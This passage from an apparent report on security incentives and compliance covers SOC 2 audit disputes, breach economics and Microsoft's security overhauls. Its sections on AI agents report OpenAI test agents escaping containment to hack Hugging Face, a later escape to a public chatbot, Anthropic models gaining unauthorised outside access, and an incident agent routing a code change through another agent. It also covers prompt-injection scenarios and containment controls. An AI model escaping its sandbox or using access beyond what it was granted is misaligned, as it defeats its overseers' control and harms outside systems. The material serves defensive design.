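In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik acknowledged that a document linking to draft audit reports had been publicly accessible. Delve also accepts that it used templates and needed to change its auditor network. If the attacker story is true, it affects how we judge the accuser, but not whether the drafts are genuine.

Delve has a good point about shared wording, because hundreds of companies may well use the same controls. The shared results are much harder to explain. If each client had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about two in a million. Somebody almost certainly filled in those results in advance. But the documents were drafts, and the auditors could have tested the controls and corrected the text before signing, so the drafts alone don't establish fraud.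 The auditors' working papers would be better evidence.

The accounting profession's rules support a similar distinction between controls and tests. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* warns about audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures, though it doesn't name Delve. The AICPA considers such audits "nonconforming", meaning they materially fail its professional standards. It planned to contact the accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work from June 2026. When these reviewers see signs of trouble, such as an implausibly short timetable, they may now compare about five audits from one firm instead of reading just one.

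The dispute soon reached LiteLLM, which many AI developers rely on for software that connects applications to more than 100 models. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of its package, which were designed to steal passwords and cloud credentials and stayed up for about 40 minutes. TechInformed reports that the attack came through a compromised security scanner, and that LiteLLM blamed part of the damage on using long-lived release credentials and not pinning the scanner to a specific version. TechCrunch had reported that Delve handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, and LiteLLM soon announced that it would get certified again through another company.

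No evidence shows that better audits would have stopped the attack. A thorough auditor might have accepted the same credentials if LiteLLM's own policy allowed them. Customers who had relied on the certificates still had to replace their stolen passwords. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies may bear the legal consequences if a certificate they relied on proves flawed.

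### The White House drops mandatory attestations

The US government has also argued over whether paperwork improves security. After Russian hackers allegedly used SolarWinds software to enter federal agencies, the Biden administration introduced a common form for suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. Agencies couldn't buy software from suppliers that didn't make the declaration.

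On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office ended that requirement. Its director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks, and did not address insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and decide how to check it. They may still use the old form, or require suppliers to list the components in their software.

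Nick Leiserson, a cyber official under Biden, says in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* that the change left nothing in the form's place. He disputes that the form was burdensome, since the government had estimated the paperwork at three hours and 20 minutes. He expects suppliers to face more work if each agency writes its own form, and thinks the government has given up a chance to use its buying power to improve software for everyone. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers. Mackey, who works for Black Duck, which sells software security tools, argues in *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* that a declaration holds suppliers accountable for what they deliver.

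A form that takes three hours to fill out can't show that a product is secure, but it wasn't meant to do that alone, and a false declaration to the government can have legal consequences. Vought's memo offers no evidence that the form diverted money from security. Tailored checks would be better than a declaration if agencies carried them out, but the checks require skilled staff. An agency without such staff may end up requiring a form anyway, or requiring nothing.

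### What compliance achieves

Many companies would do less about security without outside demands. A start-up preparing for its first audit may have to list its accounts, close those of former staff, turn on logging and decide who responds to an incident. These steps address the ordinary lapses behind many breaches. Despite their results, Angst and colleagues call basic measures such as firewalls necessary for an organisation's survival.

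An audit also gives the security team a deadline and an argument that managers understand. In the invented example from earlier, a manager who counted only the company's losses over one year found that narrow credentials cost $60,000 more than they saved. If a contract worth $100,000 in profit depended on those credentials, the work would net the company $40,000, and the same manager would approve it even if she didn't care about security.

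This works only if the vendor has to do the security work to meet the buyer's demand. If the contract depends on a SOC 2 report, and the vendor can get one without narrowing the agent's access, the $100,000 pays for the report and the agent's credential keeps the same access. By contrast, when DeepDelver's stricter customers asked for the penetration test itself, the company began doing the missing work, although too late to save several deals.

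A minimum standard also helps some companies more than others. At a company with no security staff, an audit may be the first time anybody reviews the accounts on its systems, while a capable security team may be pulled away from more useful work. This could help explain why voluntary investment did better than mandated investment in the hospital data.

### Documents or evidence in the rules for agents

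Recent rules and guidance for agents differ in whether they call for documents or for evidence that a control works. The Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies published guidance on agents in May 2026, but it is only advice, and companies don't have to prove that they have followed it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, though buyers and regulators often adopt them later. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, released its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. A tester can turn each entry into an attack, but a vendor can also write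 "we address the OWASP Top 10" in a questionnaire without testing anything.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and comes closer to requiring evidence. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, which must have secure default settings and limited exposure to attack. Manufacturers must test their products regularly and keep test reports in a technical file that authorities can demand. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. But for most products, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. An agent sold purely as an online service may fall outside the Act, which covers remote services mainly when a product depends on them.

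SOC 2 may change at about the same time. Fitzgerald (2026), writing for the compliance vendor Secureframe, reports that in late October the AICPA proposed the first substantive rewrite of its 2017 criteria. The draft adds criteria on resilience testing and data disposal. It also adds AI risk to many of the "points of focus", which guide auditors but aren't requirements. Comments close on 15 January 2027.

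| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | What a company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agent guidance | Voluntary, published May 2026 | Nothing |
| NIST initiative | Voluntary, began February 2026 | Nothing |
| OWASP list | Voluntary, released December 2025 | Nothing, unless a buyer tests against it |
| US software attestation form | Optional since January 2026 | A signed declaration, if an agency asks |
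| SOC 2 Type II | In use; new criteria proposed for audits starting from 31 December 2027 | Evidence that its chosen controls operated |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force; most duties from December 2027 | Technical documents, including test reports |

Nothing in the table specifically requires a vendor to request another customer's record with its agent's credential and show that the database refuses. A buyer can get this test within the existing system by asking the vendor to list this limit on the agent's access among its SOC 2 controls. The auditor would then have to test the limit, and a failure would appear in the report. The vendor of the narrow support agent could agree at once, but the vendor of the broad one would have to rebuild its product first.

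## What an incident changes, and how long the change lasts

Suppose the support agent with broad access sends several thousand customer records to a stranger. A month earlier, an engineer asked for money to narrow the agent's credential, and had to argue from a 10 per cent chance of something that had never happened. Now the affected customers can be identified, and some of them are calling. A regulator wants documents, and the chief executive, who had never heard of the credential, wants to know why the agent could read every record. The engineer can send her the same proposal as before, and nobody will ask how likely a leak is.

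An incident can also change the financial calculation. In the invented example, narrow credentials cost $300,000 and saved the company $240,000 a year by cutting the yearly chance of a $4 million loss by six percentage points. If managers come to expect a $1 million fine on top of their other losses, the expected loss from an incident rises to $5 million and the work pays for itself within a year. That is enough to reverse the decision, even if another incident is no more likely than before.

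The new attitude may not last, though. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) tracked how many households in US communities bought flood insurance before and after floods. Purchases rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to their old level within about a decade. They also rose, by about a third as much, in places that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with places that had. Unlike households, companies can build a lesson into software or release rules that remain after people forget the incident, but they can also lose the people who remember why the rules exist.

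### The warnings before July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's decisions before and after show how much more an incident can influence a company than a warning can.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into it and decided that the evaluation, a test of what the models could do, didn't need to stop.

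OpenAI intervened only after an internal service failed on 4 July. It took the service offline, revoked credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. The leaders who handled the failure didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

That response fixed the failure but not the conditions that had allowed it. The evaluations still ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, and the company's closest monitoring still didn't cover every evaluation. One way to tell whether a fix changes the underlying conditions is to ask if it would have stopped a different failure with the same cause. Blocking one known route doesn't help if the agents find another, but monitoring what they do might.

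When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

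OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the service and should have added monitoring before continuing. He calls the failure to do so negligence.

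His criticism seems strongest for the decision to restart in July, when OpenAI knew about an outage and a confirmed flaw. The June decision is easier to understand. The models were taking a cybersecurity test, so suspicious activity may have looked like a normal part of it. Stopping would have had an immediate downside, and staff did not yet know of any harm to people outside the company.

### What OpenAI changed

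Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could safely restart. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, also describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

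OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It redesigned network controls so that one compromised workload or service shouldn't be enough to open a route to the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges. These are the kind of design constraints described at the start, but OpenAI was adding them to research already under way. It had to move existing work into the new environments, and much of that work stopped in the meantime.

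OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models above a certain level of capability. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models, not counting the computing used to train them, though the figure varies a good deal between kinds of work.

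OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites outside experts who estimate that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. The delays may well have cost more, since pausing a training run also delays the research that depends on it.

It's less clear how much of this OpenAI did because of the incident. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underscored their urgency. Its other reason was Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*,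 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached it (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Forlini notes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so it might have had to slow down even if its agents had never left the test environment.

The dates help separate the two causes. OpenAI paused the research runs immediately after the incident, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) places the two-week training halt in late July. Both came before the finding about Astra, while the requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools came after it. The incident probably caused the first halt, and Astra probably made the later rules stricter. Eight days after the remark to reporters, OpenAI described the safeguards as a response to the incident and, separately, to Astra.

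OpenAI also faced outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in late August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. Lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). The subpoena came too late to explain the July halt, but it gave OpenAI a reason not to relax quickly.

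Anthropic reacted differently to incidents of its own. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after having internet access by mistake. Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but the contrast shows that executives can still choose whether to stop work after an incident, and that their choice depends partly on how they explain what went wrong.

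### What restarted

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. On 25 September, the company announced a second pause. It said that before resuming, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others.

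Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient. This is true of containment, since a single gap in the network restrictions let the agent out, but detection had improved a great deal. In the summer, about eight weeks passed between the first team's observation and the discovery that agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff began reviewing it three minutes later, as 吴 (2026) reports for Chinese state television in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. Ending the run still took two and a half hours, which the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes as a failure of the kill switch.

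OpenAI fixed that failure by adding blocking controls in two independent layers. Three days after announcing the second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. These were early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to put them into practice.

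The pause delayed OpenAI's research but not the product that brings in revenue. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that OpenAI released a new model rated Critical four days after announcing the pause. There is a case for treating research and products differently, since OpenAI had already said that later tests suggested the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the July incident.

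By 23 October OpenAI was describing how it would resume training with stronger defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that it had built offline environments and set its strongest models to attack the boundaries. On 18 November it described its safeguards again. It now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training runs offline and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. That isn't directly comparable with September's two and a half hours, which also included any time staff spent deciding what to do.

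Four months after July, OpenAI had tightened its controls. But that is a short time, and the September escape renewed the pressure just as training was resuming. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

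### How much breached companies hire

OpenAI is an unusual company, and its incident was unusually public. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, by Sarah Bana, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, studied more ordinary companies by combining records of breaches with companies' online job advertisements. Because the breaches happened at different times, the researchers could compare changes in job advertising at companies that had just been breached with changes at companies that hadn't.

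After a breach, the likelihood that a company advertised a cybersecurity job rose by about two percentage points. Companies also sought public relations staff, often before security staff. The average breached company was willing to spend an extra $61,961 a year on wages for security, public relations and legal jobs combined.

That would pay for about half of one experienced security engineer in the US, and some of it went on managing publicity. It is an average, so most companies probably hired nobody while a few hired several people. It also counts only advertised jobs. A company could respond strongly without advertising any, by buying new software, bringing in a consulting firm or moving its own engineers onto security work. OpenAI's response would hardly show up in this data, because the company mostly stopped work, moved it and spent more on computing.

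The public relations jobs still show that a breach creates a publicity problem as well as a security problem. Customers and journalists want a statement within the week, when nobody outside the company can tell whether it has limited what its credentials can access.

### What breaches cost shareholders

Companies may respond weakly to a breach because it doesn't cost them much. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, found that companies' shares lost about 0.6 per cent around the announcement of a breach, relative to how they would normally have moved with the market. The loss was statistically significant at first, but within days the researchers could no longer distinguish it from ordinary movements.

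Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found a somewhat larger effect in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*. When attackers took personal financial information, such as card numbers, the company's shares fell by roughly 1 per cent over three days. Shares did not fall significantly after other attacks. The companies that had financial information stolen later cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened their risk management, which suggests that boards do react when shareholders lose money.

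For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.6 per cent loss is $60 million, almost a thousand times the extra wages in Bana and colleagues' study. The new staff would justify those wages by cutting the yearly chance of another such loss by only a tenth of a percentage point. So a large company that hires only the equivalent of half an engineer after a breach isn't simply following its shareholders' interests.

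The managers who set the budget may see the loss differently. Share prices often move by 0.6 per cent on a day with no news, so a manager can easily attribute the fall to something else, especially if it seems to reverse within the week. And if the manager holds few shares, other shareholders bear most of the $60 million loss.

For small companies, the penalty is modest. Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016) put the cost of a typical incident at less than $200,000, or about 0.4 per cent of the company's yearly revenue. An extra $62,000 a year in wages looks generous compared with a loss of that size. So the small penalty best explains a weak response at the companies with the least to lose. At large companies, it probably matters more that the people who make the decision are not the ones who bear the loss.

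Investors may punish agent failures less often than database breaches. The invoice agent that renewed a contract without authority would not leak any card numbers, nor would an assistant that moved the wrong delivery. If share prices react mainly to stolen financial data, a company could have several such failures without its investors noticing.

### Microsoft after 2002

Microsoft's history provides a much longer test than OpenAI's of whether an overhaul lasts. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to the software. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent every employee a memo titled *Trustworthy Computing*. Whenever staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security".

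The Windows developers largely stopped writing features for about two months. About 8,500 people took security training and searched existing code for flaws. Microsoft put the cost at around $100 million. In 2004 the company turned the exercise into a compulsory process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Before writing code, a team had to work out how an attacker might abuse its design. Later it had to run tools that look for common mistakes and pass a final security review before release.

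Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped develop the process, reported early results in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Windows Server 2003 had 24 serious security bulletins over a period in which its predecessor, Windows 2000, had 62. Microsoft did the counting, and the number of bulletins depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws as well as on how many exist. But a three-fifths drop is large, and outsiders were hardly losing interest in Windows at the time.

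The change lasted partly because Microsoft made it part of how every team worked, so new managers followed it even if they hadn't read the memo. The Slammer and Blaster worms, which spread widely in 2003, also helped by making it harder for anyone inside the company to argue that the emergency was over. The following year, Microsoft shipped a major update to Windows XP that turned on the firewall by default.

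### Warnings that Microsoft set aside

In 2014 Microsoft stopped running Trustworthy Computing as a separate unit, moving much of it into the cloud division and its policy work into the legal department. Scott Charney, who led the group, said he had designed the changes himself and that they didn't reflect any loss of commitment. His argument is reasonable, since security specialists can often do more inside an engineering team than outside one, but they may also find it harder to object to that team's plans.

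A 2024 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, had found a weakness in a product that many customers used to sign in to cloud services. An attacker who had already broken into a customer's own servers could use it to pose as any employee and read material in the cloud, leaving few traces. Harris said he pressed colleagues for years to warn customers and offer them a temporary fix. He said product managers resisted because Microsoft might lose government business and an advantage over a competitor if it warned the public. He left in 2020. Months later, it became public that Russian hackers had used the weakness in the SolarWinds campaign, after getting into their victims' networks by other means.

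Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that protecting customers was always its highest priority, that it had reviewed the issue several times, and that its assessment matched the industry consensus. The last point has some force, because the attack worked only after an intruder had taken control of an important server, and many security teams would have considered the customer's defences already lost by then. But Harris wanted customers to know about the risk, and a warning would have been useful to them whoever was at fault.

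In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so they could make their own passes. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable, and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

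One of the board's findings suggests that an incident can also make a company less safe. Microsoft used to replace these signing keys by hand, but stopped after a replacement went wrong in 2021 and caused a major outage. It had no automatic system to take over, and no alarm to tell staff that a key was too old. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have been out of use by the time of the attack. Microsoft had given up a security measure in response to an outage that was visible and affected many people, while the risk of keeping an old key was invisible until somebody stole one.

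The board also cited Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. That may be slightly unfair to the 2002 reforms, which mainly addressed mistakes in code that Microsoft shipped to customers. Its development process continued throughout. The later failures involved a decision not to warn customers and the way the company ran its own cloud. Microsoft had changed the conditions that let the worms spread, but its business then moved to the cloud, where other conditions mattered more.

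Microsoft responded that the events had shown a need for "a new culture of engineering security" in its own networks, but noted that no organisation is immune to attackers with ample resources. In testimony to Congress in June 2024, its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report and promised to act on all 16 recommendations that applied to the company.

### The Secure Future Initiative

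Microsoft began a second overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Two months later it discovered that Russian hackers were reading its executives' email, having guessed the password of an old test account that had no second sign-in check. In May 2024 the company expanded the programme. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, nearly the same instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier.

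This time Microsoft tied security to executives' pay and made it part of every employee's performance review. For the financial year beginning in July 2024, a third of the individual performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus depended on the board's assessment of their work on cybersecurity. Because directors judge that work as a whole, executives have less reason to chase one easily counted number, which was the danger in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. But outsiders can't see how strict the directors are.

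Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the previous year because of the security failures, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent, to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. By asking for the cut, he publicly accepted responsibility, and few chief executives have volunteered for one. But the cut of around $5.5 million equalled about 7 per cent of his total pay, so his income depended far more on the company's share price than on its security.

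Microsoft's April 2025 progress report described the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time on the programme for 11 months. Some of the work repaired earlier failures. The company moved its signing keys into specialised hardware and automated their replacement, so nobody had to choose between a risky manual change and leaving an old key in place. To address underlying weaknesses, it also deleted 6.3 million unused tenants, which are separate customer or test areas in its cloud, similar to the one that let the Russian hackers in. By April 2025, 92 per cent of employees' everyday work accounts used a sign-in method that resists phishing, and a November 2025 report put the figure above 99 per cent.

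By Microsoft's own account, the programme was far from finished in April 2025, 17 months after it began. Five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete, and another 11 had made significant progress. Most of the figures describe activity or coverage. They show that Microsoft removed many possible ways for attackers to get in, but not how often attackers still succeed.

In July 2025, Microsoft released a fix for flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, after a researcher demonstrated them at a hacking competition. Attackers found a way around the fix, and the security firm Eye Security counted about 400 compromised systems. Microsoft acknowledged that the fix was incomplete and issued stronger ones within days. No security programme could have removed every flaw from software that old, but the first fix, like OpenAI's repair a year later, blocked the demonstrated route and left a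 similar one open.

In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board therefore couldn't check whether that culture had improved. After that, the main public evidence on the overhaul came from Microsoft's own progress reports.

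## Design practices that put security in from the start

Microsoft began both of its overhauls after attackers had got in. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, explains that the company tries to set limits on its staff's agents before the agents go into use.

### Four questions about a proposed agent

Anthropic's reviewers start by asking what untrusted content the agent will read, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. They then ask what actions it can take and on whose behalf. To judge how much damage a failure could do, they ask whether it would expose one file or the whole organisation, and whether it would be an annoyance or a serious incident. Finally, they ask what they will be able to observe, including whether they can tell the agent's actions from the user's in the logs. They aim to find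 the conditions under which they would approve the agent, and then to apply least privilege.

One of Anthropic's own agents helps respond to security incidents. It reads production logs, opens a chat channel in Slack, brings in the right people and drafts a report afterwards. The table compares Anthropic's answers for that agent with those the two engineers could have given for their email assistant.

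| Question | Incident-response agent | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it read? | None, in Anthropic's view: only its own logs and internal Slack | Every email from outside, and any web page it opens |
| What can it do, and for whom? | Read logs, create documents and post in Slack, from its own account | Read the whole mailbox and email anyone, in the user's name |
| How much harm could follow? | Mildly sensitive log lines posted in a restricted channel | Years of a customer's mail sent to a stranger |
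| What can the company observe? | Every action, in its central security monitoring | Little, until the engineers start logging requests |

If the engineers had written down the answers for the email assistant in advance, the first two would have shown them the danger: strangers can influence it, and it can email anyone. They could have let it write drafts but not send them. Clinton recommends this default for a personal agent that handles email and also reads search results.

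Clinton finds accountability clearest when an agent has its own account and does one job, or when an employee at a keyboard answers for what the agent does with their credentials. Accountability becomes unclear when an agent acts under a person's identity in systems that person isn't watching, as the email assistant would if it answered messages overnight.

Anthropic's answer to the first question may be too generous. Clinton treats the logs as trusted because they are Anthropic's own, reasoning that an injection would need an insider or a compromised account. But a public service's logs often record text that outsiders send, such as the web addresses they request. A team copying this approach should check who can influence a log's contents as well as who owns it. Clinton also puts the agent-specific risk at "near zero" when an agent reads nothing untrusted. The invoice agent that tried to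 renew a contract is a counterexample, since no attacker was involved.

OpenAI recommends testing an agent by following a malicious instruction to the boundary that should stop it, and a team can also do this on paper. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The project's files contain a malicious instruction to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The project's rules should block both changes, and the agent should be able to propose a fix but not add it to the product. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches customers without another decision.

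### What a model upgrade changed

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the incident agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent recognised that it had found the cause of the fault and that the person on call hadn't arrived. It couldn't edit code, so it used Slack to ask another agent that could for a fix. The second agent submitted a change, and a person reviewed it before it went into production. Anthropic's staff later worked out the agent's reasoning from the logs.

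Anthropic's assessment treated Slack as a way to send messages. But a coding agent was on the same service, so a message could also start a code change. The assessment had looked right because the older model had never started one that way.

Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what its current model seems unable to do. A supposed inability can disappear as soon as the company changes models, and the permission settings won't show it. The human review of code still worked after the upgrade because it didn't depend on the model. According to Clinton, the worst possible outcome was a proposed code change that contained a line from the production logs.

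The control worked in this case, but it belonged to the second agent. If that agent had been able to deploy code on its own, the incident agent would have gained power over production without anyone deciding to grant it. A team should therefore treat anything other agents will do at its agent's request as part of that agent's reach, and repeat its boundary tests whenever the model changes. OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but it doesn't list a new model as a reason for one.

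Upgrades also make written assessments outdated. Many companies keep a risk register, a list of known risks with a score and an owner for each, and review it every quarter. A register reviewed in October 2025 could have kept listing the incident agent as unable to affect code until the next review in January. Clinton recommends a live register, in which software rescores risks as systems change and sends the new scores to people with the authority to accept the risks. That software could be an agent, but a person still has to accept the risk.

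### Four controls and what they cost users

The simplest control is to leave an action out of the agent's tool list. For example, a company that fears losing its production database can remove the delete action. This works even if the model badly misjudges the situation, provided the agent can't do the same thing another way. Clinton warns that an agent using an engineer's browser or command line may be able to. The restriction also creates work for the user. If an agent can write drafts but not send them, a user who spends 15 seconds checking and sending each of 40 drafts spends ten minutes a day on them, and approval fatigue may set in.

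Anthropic also keeps credentials out of the environment where the agent runs. Remote sessions of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, run in a temporary sandbox. The agent's requests to other services go through a proxy, a separate program that adds the real credential before passing each request on. An attacker who takes over the sandbox finds no password or token to steal but can still make harmful requests through the proxy, so the credential's permissions also have to be limited. With this setup, users can't connect a new service by pasting in a key and have to wait for someone to add it. If the proxy fails, all their connected tools stop working.

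By July 2026, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff submitted for review. Clinton says the company can do this safely mainly because the agent works on temporary machines, separate from production keys, and because a person reviews each change.

Clinton calls restricting outbound traffic the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic leaving the sandbox passes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure and that allows only approved destinations. A hijacked agent may still collect confidential data, but it can't send the data to the attacker's server. It could still alter records, or leak data through an approved destination, as happened with the expired domain on Salesforce's list. Users will probably notice this restriction most, because the assistant can't research a new supplier until somebody approves the supplier's website.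 Strict limits can remove much of an agent's value. The Record reports that someone who proposed a defence against injection accepted it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

By default, Anthropic rolls out new agents in stages, enabling a small group, watching what happens and then expanding access. OpenAI advises companies to document credible failures and abuses before widening an agent's reach. Starting small limits how many people an early mistake can affect, but it reveals common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If 20 employees each give an agent ten tasks a day for ten days, the trial covers 2,000 tasks. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has an 86 per cent chance of appearing during that trial, while one that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 2 per cent chance. An attacker may also wait until the agent has more users. Meanwhile, employees outside the trial have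 to do without the agent or find another one themselves.

### Whether telling developers is enough

A company could tell every team to apply these controls, and experiments on a much simpler task, storing passwords, show how much such an instruction achieves. A website should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is impractical to reverse. Before hashing, the website should add random text, called a salt, to each password so that identical passwords produce different hashes.

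Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) studied 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, and a second study brought the total to 40. The students had to finish the registration system for a university social network. The researchers asked half of them to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others. Of the 20 students they asked, 12 stored passwords with some level of security, compared with none of the other 20.

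Many of the students said they would have done better for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelance developers. They excluded one who suspected the job was part of a study. Of the 21 freelancers who were told to store passwords securely, 13 did so in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not told to.

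The researchers counted any hash as secure, even outdated ones that attackers can break quickly. Only five of the 21 freelancers they had asked scored six points out of seven, the level that later studies treat as the industry standard. Eight freelancers across the two groups used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and one of them thought it was "very tough to decrypt".

Planning before coding improves security less when developers aren't given a security goal. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 61 developers to write a specification before their code, but did not mention security. Their code averaged 1.03 out of seven for security, compared with 0.47 for 77 developers who could start coding at once. Only two of the 138 developers scored six points.

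Developers still need to be asked for security when they use AI assistants. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 80 freelancers in 2024. Of the 40 who weren't told about security, 32 first submitted code that left passwords unprotected, compared with about nine of the 40 who were told. Today's assistants are much stronger and might add protection without being asked. But one student in a related laboratory study ignored the secure method ChatGPT recommended while using the rest of its answer.

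Asking for security after the first submission also worked well. Freelancers with no instructions averaged 1.3 points at first, but 5.2 after the researchers asked those with unprotected passwords to fix them. Freelancers whose only special instruction was to store passwords securely averaged 4.0 on their first submission. This fits the earlier evidence on late fixes, because nothing else depended on the password code yet.

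### Shared components and secure defaults

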